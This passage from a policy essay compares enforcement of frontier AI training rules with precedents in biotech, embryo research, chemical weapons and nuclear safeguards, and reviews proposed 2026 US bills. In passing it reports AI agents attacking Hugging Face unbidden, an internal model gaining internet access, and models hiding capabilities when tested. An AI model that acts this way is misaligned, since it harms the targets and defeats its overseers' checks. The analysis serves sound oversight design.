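The best-documented breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where a team was racing several others to clone the gene for rat insulin. In January 1977, the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new vector called pBR322, but the director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard of the approval by telephone and apparently thought it was enough to use the vector. On February 4, the team learned that they also needed the director's certification. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least March 3. Ullrich destroyed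 the bacteria on March 19, and the team cloned the gene again with a vector that the NIH certified in April.

Nobody reported the breach formally. The head of the laboratory telephoned the NIH's deputy director for science, and later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard rumors through a technician in May. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of the breach on September 9, when a reporter for the journal *Science* called about it. The story appeared three weeks later, about eight months after the experiments began.

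The Senate held hearings, and the university and the NIH investigated and took no further action. In 1995, a federal court hearing the university's patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly reviewed the team's notebooks and letters and found that the researchers had knowingly kept using the uncertified vector and had published data from it as if they came from the certified one. The university disputed this. An appeals court later reversed the ruling against the patent because the choice of vector would not have mattered to a patent examiner. The earlier investigators had missed important evidence, which emerged 18 years after the event only because a rival company had the power to demand documents.

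The vector turned out to be safer than the permitted ones, so the breach harmed nobody and left no sign outside the laboratory. The same could be true of an undeclared training run.

Withdrawing funds worked better against Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In July 1980, he put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university's review board was still considering his proposal. The board rejected it the day after he finished. Rumors spread among blood specialists, Cline denied them to an NIH ethicist, and the Los Angeles Times broke the story in October. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the investigators' report to his funding applications.

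Funders can also penalize researchers who followed the safety rules. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, asked for the NIH's files and found that a required agreement for Charles Thomas's laboratory at Harvard was missing. Thomas's recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months before investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules. The filing requirement was still useful, because it let an outsider with access to the files see that a document was missing.

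Companies faced neither risk. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted in 1981 that the NIH could not penalize a company even if it found a violation. It thought companies still had reason to comply, because a court might use the guidelines to judge whether a company was negligent, and Congress might pass a law if companies behaved badly. AI companies have similar reasons to keep their voluntary promises. Patricia King, a lawyer on the NIH's advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve industrial projects but had no authority over them.

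The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations and found no evidence of any by industry. It concluded little from this, since researchers might have followed the rules or violations might have gone undetected.

The guidelines also went out of date quickly. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years, partly because the NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. By the end of 1980, as fears faded, about 97% of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review. Lawmakers who write a compute threshold into a statute could face the same delay, although they may need to tighten the rule rather than relax it.

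### A city that covered private laboratories

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, passed its own rules without waiting for Congress. The city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, regardless of who funded it. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories, and it had to create a way for laboratory staff to report violations.

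The fine was only $200 a day, or $18,000 for a 90-day violation. But the city's health commissioner could also close the laboratory, a far greater threat to a company. In 1981, the city council extended the rules, mainly with private manufacturers in mind, and made the companies share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

Cambridge's rules did not keep the industry away. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, counted more than 40 companies doing recombinant DNA work in the city. Both worked in the city's health department, but the growth of biotechnology there is not in doubt. The companies probably came mainly for the universities. An AI developer is less tied to one place because its researchers can use chips in another state or country, so a local training rule would be easier to avoid.

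### Embryo research in Britain and China

Britain requires a license for all research on human embryos, whether publicly or privately funded. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues licenses that last up to four years and inspects a research center before granting or renewing its license, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*.

The license names the building where the work may take place and a person responsible for the work. Under HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022), officials may enter at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch the work. The center has 28 days to answer a written request for information. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires an inspection at least every two years and lets a magistrate authorize a search by force if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offense. HFEA's *Annual report and accounts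 2025 to 2026* states that the regulator inspected all licensed clinics as required that year.

In Britain, no license can allow researchers to keep an embryo for more than 14 days, and a researcher who does so can go to prison for up to ten years. An inspector can check compliance by comparing dates in the laboratory's records. No British laboratory is publicly known to have broken the limit.

That record is less impressive than it looks, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. For its first 25 years, the law prohibited something that scientists couldn't do. In 2016, two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. The limit now hinders research, and in 2024 the HFEA recommended raising it to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Progress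 Educational Trust, a charity that supports the change, believes the current limit discourages projects that would come close to 14 days. If so, British laboratories are stopping well short of the limit, perhaps because a center that lost its license could do no embryo research at all.

In 2003, China's health ministry prohibited the use of genetically altered embryos for reproduction, but the rules carried no clear criminal penalty and relied heavily on hospitals and their ethics committees. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos and had them implanted. The first babies, twin girls, were born in October 2018. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents.

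MIT Technology Review revealed the project in November, after the team had entered it in a public registry of clinical trials. Several American scientists already knew of He Jiankui's plans. The Associated Press reported that one had heard about the pregnancy in April, but none of them alerted the public. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

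A British scientist could try the same thing in secret, but would need donated embryos and skilled embryologists. Most of these are in clinics that inspectors already visit, and a clinic that helped would risk losing its license.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

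The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons program anyway, largely through Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Making weapons required much of the same equipment, so analysts could not tell from satellite images what a building was for. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years.

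Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, went to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed. Alibek said Biopreparat had more than 30,000 staff. If that many people had worked there from 1975 until Pasechnik defected, the rate would be one defection per 435,000 or so person-years, or roughly two in a million per person per year. This is close to the rate of four in a million that Grimes estimated from other secrets. But many of the staff did not know the real purpose of their work, and those who did had reason to fear the Soviet secret police.

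Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 regularly enter private companies' plants. Whether a plant must be declared or can be inspected depends on how much of a chemical it handles. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A country must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it a year, and inspectors can visit plants above ten tonnes with 48 hours' notice. They check the plant's records and equipment against its declaration. The company can hide trade secrets from them, for example by covering a control panel, if it finds another way to show that it is complying.

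These inspections mostly confirm what a country has declared. Member countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had carried out more chemical attacks. A member country can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member country at very short notice. None did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another country is politically risky and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

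The convention also places few limits on small-scale research. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of even the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine without declaring it. The drafters accepted that they could not monitor every chemist, and a training rule would need a similar exception for experiments on a few chips.

### Nuclear material and Natanz

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The goal of the standard agreement, from the early 1970s, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. It defines timely as within about a month for material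 that is ready for use in a weapon, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that still needs enriching.

The accounting at each site works like a shop's stock check:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 518, they have to decide whether the missing two kilograms are a measurement error. Fuel rods are easy to count, but powders and liquids are not. At a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and, at the largest plants, inspectors who are on site at all times.

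None of this finds material that a country never declared. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The IAEA's director visited the site, a uranium enrichment plant, in February 2003.

Iran may not have breached its arrangement with the IAEA by building the plant in secret, because it had to provide the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but it stopped applying this requirement in 2007. The EU's rule on large training runs has a similar weakness to the 180-day rule, since a developer can start training before its notice is due.

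The inspectors who followed up the tip found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to report uranium it imported in 1991 and by secretly testing centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed sampling at the workshop and renovated the building first, but the inspectors' swabs still picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed that December. The sanctions did not end the dispute, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

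Iraq had already shown that a country could run a secret nuclear program beside a declared one. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the program, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. An inspector who can see only the clusters an AI developer has declared could likewise miss work done on undeclared ones.

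### How the breaches came out

| Breach | Began | Came out | Delay | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified vector at UCSF | January 1977 | September 1977 | 8 months | A reporter |
| Cline's experiments on patients | July 1980 | October 1980 | 3 months | Rumors among colleagues, then a reporter |
| He's gene-edited babies | By April 2018 | November 2018 | At least 7 months | A reporter |
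| Soviet biological weapons program | 1975, when the treaty took effect | 1989, to Western governments | 14 years | A defector |
| Iran's unreported uranium | 1991 | 2003 | 12 years | Inspectors, after an exile group's tip |

Routine inspection started none of these discoveries, but that doesn't make it useless. Four of the five cases had no routine inspectors, and a breach that an inspector catches early rarely becomes famous. Inspections may also have deterred other breaches. Without inspectors and their swabs, Iran could have kept denying the exile group's wider allegations. But an authority that relied on scheduled visits alone would have missed every case in the table, so it also needs tips and the power to follow them up.

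The three breaches by scientists came out within a year, while the two by governments took more than a decade. A breach by an AI company would probably take somewhere in between. A company has no secret police to keep its staff quiet, and they change jobs often. But it can make money from a model without explaining how it trained it, whereas scientists usually want credit for a discovery and have to tell someone to get it. UCSF announced its insulin gene at a press conference, and He Jiankui had been preparing to publicize his work.

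### What gave the research rules force

A scarce physical input helped regulators in two of these fields. British researchers get embryos through licensed clinics, and very few facilities can produce plutonium. Advanced chips are the equivalent for AI. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Recombinant DNA research had no such bottleneck because vectors were easy to copy and share, and the NIH could do little to stop a laboratory that had a vector.

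A license deters violations only if its holder has a lot to lose. The HFEA can stop all of a center's embryo research, and Cambridge could close a laboratory. Regulators had similar leverage over Volkswagen, which needed their approval for its next models. The United States has no equivalent for AI training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify a government before a large run, and compute providers would check the notice before supplying the chips. A developer that broke the rules could then lose access to compute. This would work well against a company that rents its chips, but a company that owns its data centers would lose nothing unless the authority could also make it switch them off.

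An AI regulator could easily copy the routine access in these precedents, but not the inspection schedule. A visit every two years suits embryo research because a center does similar work from one year to the next. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips can pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so a dozen such runs could take place between one annual visit and the next. Inspectors would need to be on site permanently, as they are at the largest plutonium plants, or collect data continuously.

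Funding is the weakest of the four levers for AI. The NIH could hurt Cline because he depended on its grants. But private investors and customers pay for frontier models, so a government that canceled its contracts with a developer would take away only part of the developer's income. The government could attach conditions to those contracts, as the NIH did with grants, and apply them to all of the developer's training runs, but a developer with enough other customers could refuse.

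### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material. Each is a separate object with a serial number, so an inspector can count them exactly, like fuel rods. Accounting for how the chips were used is harder. Chip-hours are more like plutonium in a large processing plant, where a small percentage error can hide a significant quantity. In the earlier example of a company with 500,000 chips, a 6% error amounted to 30,000 chips.

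Nuclear accounting detects forbidden uses of material because the material has to be moved, as when plutonium is taken from a storeroom to make a secret bomb. The same method works for smuggled chips but not for misused ones. A chip that a developer uses for a forbidden training run stays in its rack, so a stock check would find nothing missing.

A chip also keeps no physical trace of its work once the operator has cleared its memory, whereas the particles in Tehran exposed Iran even after a renovation. Logs and power readings can show whether the chip trained a model or answered customers' questions, if someone recorded them at the time and the operator couldn't alter them. Even then, the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that power meters and bandwidth monitors added to existing chips can't verify the computation itself. Experts disagree widely about better hardware. Some think governments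 could have it in production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and others think it will never work well enough for use between rival states.

A large stock of AI chips is also less suspicious than a large stock of separated plutonium, because a company with 32,500 H100s is probably using them for lawful business. Thiodiglycol is more like AI chips, since most of it goes into harmless products. But chemical inspectors can look for pipes and tanks that an ink factory wouldn't need, whereas a data center may need no new equipment to switch from serving customers to training.

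The amount of compute that counts as a significant quantity also keeps shrinking, while for plutonium it has stayed at eight kilograms since the 1970s. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model that now takes 32,500 H100s and 90 days would take about 4,100 of the same chips for the same 90 days two years later. An AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring smaller sites, or accept that it was guarding against only the newest capabilities.

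Unlike a year of uranium enrichment, part of a training run could be repeated to check whether the company described it honestly, if the company gave a secure facility enough access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The IAEA's experience supports this, since after Iraq it asked for the right to enter more buildings as well as for better instruments.

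Finding a breach late is also worse with AI than with plutonium. Inspectors can seal or remove plutonium, and a country that loses it has to produce more. But by the time an inspector proves that a training run was illegal, the developer may have copied the weights to places the inspector doesn't know about.

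## Deciding which requirements to enforce at which stage

The difficulty of tracking down copies of a model is a reason to regulate early, but the earlier a rule applies, the fewer people can see whether a developer is obeying it. Someone drafting or judging a rule can weigh these two concerns by asking five questions:

1. What harm should the rule prevent, and when does that harm first become possible?
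2. Who would see a breach?
3. How long would they take to notice it and tell the authority?
4. Could the authority still stop the harm at that point?
5. What would the monitoring cost?

The right stage to enforce a requirement often depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A criminal can get a model's help with an attack once the developer releases it, so a test before release may prevent that. A foreign intelligence service can steal the weights as soon as the developer has saved a useful copy, perhaps weeks before training ends, so protection against theft has to start with training. A model that can run programs may also do damage before anyone has decided to use it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that got partial internet access in September because of a mistake in the network's setup. OpenAI halted part of its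 training to improve its defenses.

Whether an authority can still stop the harm depends on a comparison of times. A rule that relies on discovering breaches prevents harm only if

detection lag + time to act < time from the breach to the first harm

Suppose a developer starts an undeclared 90-day training run, and its staff will begin using the model the day after it ends. If an engineer tells the authority on day 40, and the authority needs 30 days to obtain documents and an order, it can stop the run on day 70. If the engineer waits until day 75, the order comes on day 105, when staff have been using the model for two weeks. An authority can respond to an untested release in time if the developer hosts the model, but not once the weights are public. A rule that can't be enforced in time can still deter developers, but only if the expected penalty exceeds what they gain by breaking it.

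Inspectors' salaries are a small part of the cost of monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten US companies are building frontier systems. Placing three resident evaluators at each of eight companies, at a salary of $400,000, would cost just under $10 million a year. On the earlier assumptions, a month's delay while the evaluators finished their work could cost a single developer with $50 billion in annual sales about $125 million. The cost of leaked secrets is harder to estimate, so a drafter should prefer evidence that exposes little, such as billing records, wherever it is good enough.

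### Six requirements compared

| Requirement | Evidence available today | Evidence needed | Who could supply it | Can late discovery still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large run | The developer's own notice; bills, if it rents its chips | An account of all its chip-hours | Cloud providers, auditors, staff | Yes, until the run ends |
| Permission for a run | The same | The same, plus checks during the run on what the chips are doing | Resident inspectors, monitors on chips and networks | Only if it comes early in the run |
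| Protection of weights during training | The company's own account; thefts that come to light | Results of attempted break-ins, access logs | Outside security testers | Yes, until someone steals the weights |
| Test before internal deployment | Company reports, usually published at release | Dated test results, and a log of who first used the model and when | Evaluators inside the company | Partly, by suspending use |
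| Test before release | The release and the published report | Proof that the tests took place, on the model released | Outside evaluators | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights |
| Cap on research compute | Almost none | A complete list of chips and an audited division of their use | Auditors, chip makers, power companies | Mostly, because research adds up slowly |

The requirement to test before release is the easiest of the six to enforce, and an authority could start with the public evidence it already has. The main weakness of this requirement is the quality of the tests, which an authority can improve by having outside evaluators repeat some of them.

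An authority could enforce protection of the weights sooner than any other training-stage requirement. An inspector can hire people to try to break in, which is a much more direct test than recalculating a developer's compute. The inspector can also check the security of known training runs without first finding hidden ones. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI regulation, considers security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals. Whoever drafts the requirement can start from measures OpenAI already uses, which include cutting off live internet access, isolating its training systems in several layers and using its strongest models to attack the defenses.

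Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). On the earlier assumptions, a six-week delay would cost a developer with $50 billion in sales about $170 million. Outsiders know of the delay only because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it.

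A test before internal deployment addresses incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened too early for a release test to prevent. But staff often try out a model while it is still training, so the rule has to say when deployment begins. It could begin when the model can first run code with access to the company's ordinary systems, since someone normally has to grant that access, leaving a dated record. An on-site evaluator could check the record within days. Without an on-site evaluator, the authority might learn of a violation only after an incident. Lorica finds this kind of test practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had met them.

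Enforcing a notice requirement takes much of the same evidence as enforcing a permission requirement, but late discovery matters more when permission is required. If an authority discovers an undeclared 90-day run on day 60, it can still demand most of the information a notice would have contained. If the run needed permission, the developer has already done two-thirds of the forbidden training. Requiring permission also delays honest developers, which gives them a reason to hide runs they would have been willing to report. An authority should therefore begin with notice, and require permission only after tests have shown how often it detects undeclared runs. A simple test could be to ask one team at a company to hide a small run from the auditors.

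Of the six requirements, a cap on research compute takes the most evidence to enforce, but slow detection also does the least harm. A developer that exceeds its cap for two weeks gains two weeks of extra research, and the authority can offset that by lowering the cap for the next month. An unreported run, by contrast, can produce a finished model before an auditor resolves a discrepancy.

### Regulating use, development or compute

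Some critics would leave training unregulated. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum, argues that controls on models don't work. As AI-Radar summarizes it, anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licenses and limits on open weights burden the companies that comply while others evade them. The essay proposes stricter duties for riskier uses. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar view in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but has no special regime for making hammers. The firm adds that complex rules on training would make it harder for small companies to build models but would not change a criminal's liability for fraud.

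The case for regulating use is strong when a person uses a model to cheat or injure someone. The victim can complain, investigators can look for a culprit, and courts already handle fraud cases. The evidence on hidden training runs also supports the critics' concerns about evasion.

But the hammer comparison doesn't hold when nobody chose the harmful act. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm going after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A rule about customers' uses would not have applied, because the models were still in OpenAI's own tests. The ease of copying is also a reason to check a model before its developer publishes the weights. And rules on use aren't necessarily lighter. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such rules can raise costs for every business that adopts AI, which discourages adoption and so burdens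 developers too.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development begins. It gives several reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Thieves may take a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release, and Meta's LLaMA has already spread without authorization. Further training can also undo a model's safeguards, in one case for as little as $200.

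Before training, a regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that training compute is a poor proxy for them. They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of CFG's own evidence also supports rules that apply later. If a customer can remove a model's safeguards after release, or the model's dangers appear only in use, the regulator needs to keep monitoring the model, however carefully it reviewed the training plan.

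Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest making the company the trigger for regulation instead of the model. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or compute. Annual spending appears in accounts and tax records, so an authority would know which companies to inspect without first learning of a particular training run. These records would not reveal the run itself. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count their spending together.

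Lifland would start with verified compute reports. He argues that even a rule about safeguards depends on them, because if the safeguards are missing, the authority has to stop the company's training and then check that none of its data centers is still training. He applies the same reasoning to a rule that delays the internal use of new models. An inspector would have to confirm that no internal job uses a restricted model and tell internal jobs from customers' jobs. The inspector would also have to check that the company wasn't getting the same research help through its own public service or another company's model.

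Lifland's argument is convincing for permission rules and research caps, which a developer can evade by using computers the auditor doesn't know about. But no company has yet operated such a system, and a legislature that waited for one would delay requirements that don't need it. An authority can test security at a known site, compare a release with its test report and protect whistleblowers without accounting for every chip. Lifland has medium confidence in his claim and applies it only to proposals to slow AI development. A legislature could therefore adopt these other requirements now and begin compute reports at the same time.

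### What the 2026 proposals assume about detection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the speed of AI development. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. One of his ideas is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. According to *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), this period might last 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

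Enforcing the waiting period requires an inspector to be able to tell when training ended and which model worked on each research job. The job database that Dean and Larsen propose would help, since it links each job to the AI agent that started it, but the company writes the entries. A developer could honestly report a job as capabilities research but falsely name an older model that it was allowed to use. Dean and Larsen's sample of projects would probably miss this breach, because it covers work outside capabilities research.

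Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for models that "advance the frontier". Reports issued every two weeks could reveal a breach only when the wait was nearly over or had already ended. A resident evaluator could notice a breach sooner by asking researchers which model they were using. A 90-day wait would allow about six reports and more time to investigate.

Amodei would also let the government block risky training runs. To do that, the government has to know about a run before it starts, and a developer that hides a run will also hide its risk assessment. The power would work best on declared runs, where the dispute is about how dangerous the model might be.

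Patel would require a developer to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. He worries that companies will otherwise keep their best models to themselves, and argues that a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous to use for developing other models. In his version, the waiting period starts with a public release, so nobody would need the company's records to date it. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the company was using a newer, unreleased model. Lorica doubts that months of public use would reveal the risks of giving a model access to a company's research tools. That is a fair objection to using public release as a safety test, but the release date would still help an inspector.

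Anthropic's lobbying has been more cautious than these essays. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

The FRONTIER Act is one of three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says all three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The bills rely on different people to discover the danger.

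*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan's revised version would have independent verification organizations examine developers but would set no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers would have less to measure a company against. California's law already has this problem, because a vague safety framework is hard to violate.

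Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, again with independent organizations doing the checking. Anyone could notice an unapproved public release, so enforcing this requirement would take very little new monitoring. By itself, it would not cover a model that a developer uses only in-house.

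The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It is the only one of the three whose main gate covers internal use, and its evaluators could see a breach there. The act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. Enforcing a limit on inputs would require compute accounting, and enforcing a limit on growth would require tests that companies can't easily manipulate. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight", but a drafter would have to define that phrase. Lorica asks, for instance, whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

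Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2 × 10^25 by then. The government could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as reserved for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the government would have to learn of the danger from victims, whistleblowers or the company itself. Congress could fix this by bringing the evaluators and the duty to report incidents into force on the same day as the emergency power.

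Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a group of senators was working on another bill in September. It would create a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. If that included SB 53's provisions on incident reports and whistleblower channels, the federal government would lose some of the information it needs to decide which releases to block.

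### Enforcement at home and between rivals

All of these bills depend on the authority and the developer being in the same country, or at least on a court having jurisdiction over the developer. A treaty between the United States and China would have to work without either condition.

| | Within one country | Under a treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Subpoenas for any relevant record | Records that the treaty lists |
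| Entry to buildings | Inspections required by law, or a search warrant | Agreed sites, and challenge inspections if the treaty allows them |
| Insiders | Legal protection, possibly rewards | Mostly defectors and spies |
| Missing records | The law can presume the worst and impose a fine | The other government can deny responsibility |
| A proven breach | Fines, market bans, personal liability | Sanctions, or leaving the treaty |

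A domestic authority can rely on weaker technical evidence because it can investigate further. If a classifier wrongly identifies a cluster as training, investigators can ask for the logs, question the engineers and drop the matter the same week. Under a treaty, the same false alarm could start a diplomatic dispute, and the accused government might refuse to hand over logs that reveal its best methods. Domestic investigations can also be slow, since a dispute like the one over California's subpoena to OpenAI can take months to settle in court.

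Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Any research on a company's main chips would break the rule, so an auditor would not have to decide whether a project counted as safety work. This pause would also be the easiest option to carry over into a treaty, since inspectors can verify inference more easily than permitted training.

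At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could estimate each company's risk and hold it below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Even that limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year. They consider this kind of rule the best in theory, but admit that risk estimates are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Rival governments would find it even harder to agree on the estimates, so a treaty should rely on things inspectors can count.

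A slowdown in one country leaves foreign developers free to continue. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, which nobody outside them knows well. The argument also weakens as Chinese developers approach the frontier.

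The United States and China have taken only small steps toward coordination. Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but neither side could rely on it to detect a breach because each government would decide what to report.

Enforcing requirements domestically first would make a later treaty easier to negotiate. The error rates of compute audits and chip monitors come from small experiments or theoretical estimates. If the United States ran these systems at a few of its own companies for a year, with some staff assigned to cheat, negotiators would learn the smallest violation inspectors could reliably find and could base the treaty's limits on it.
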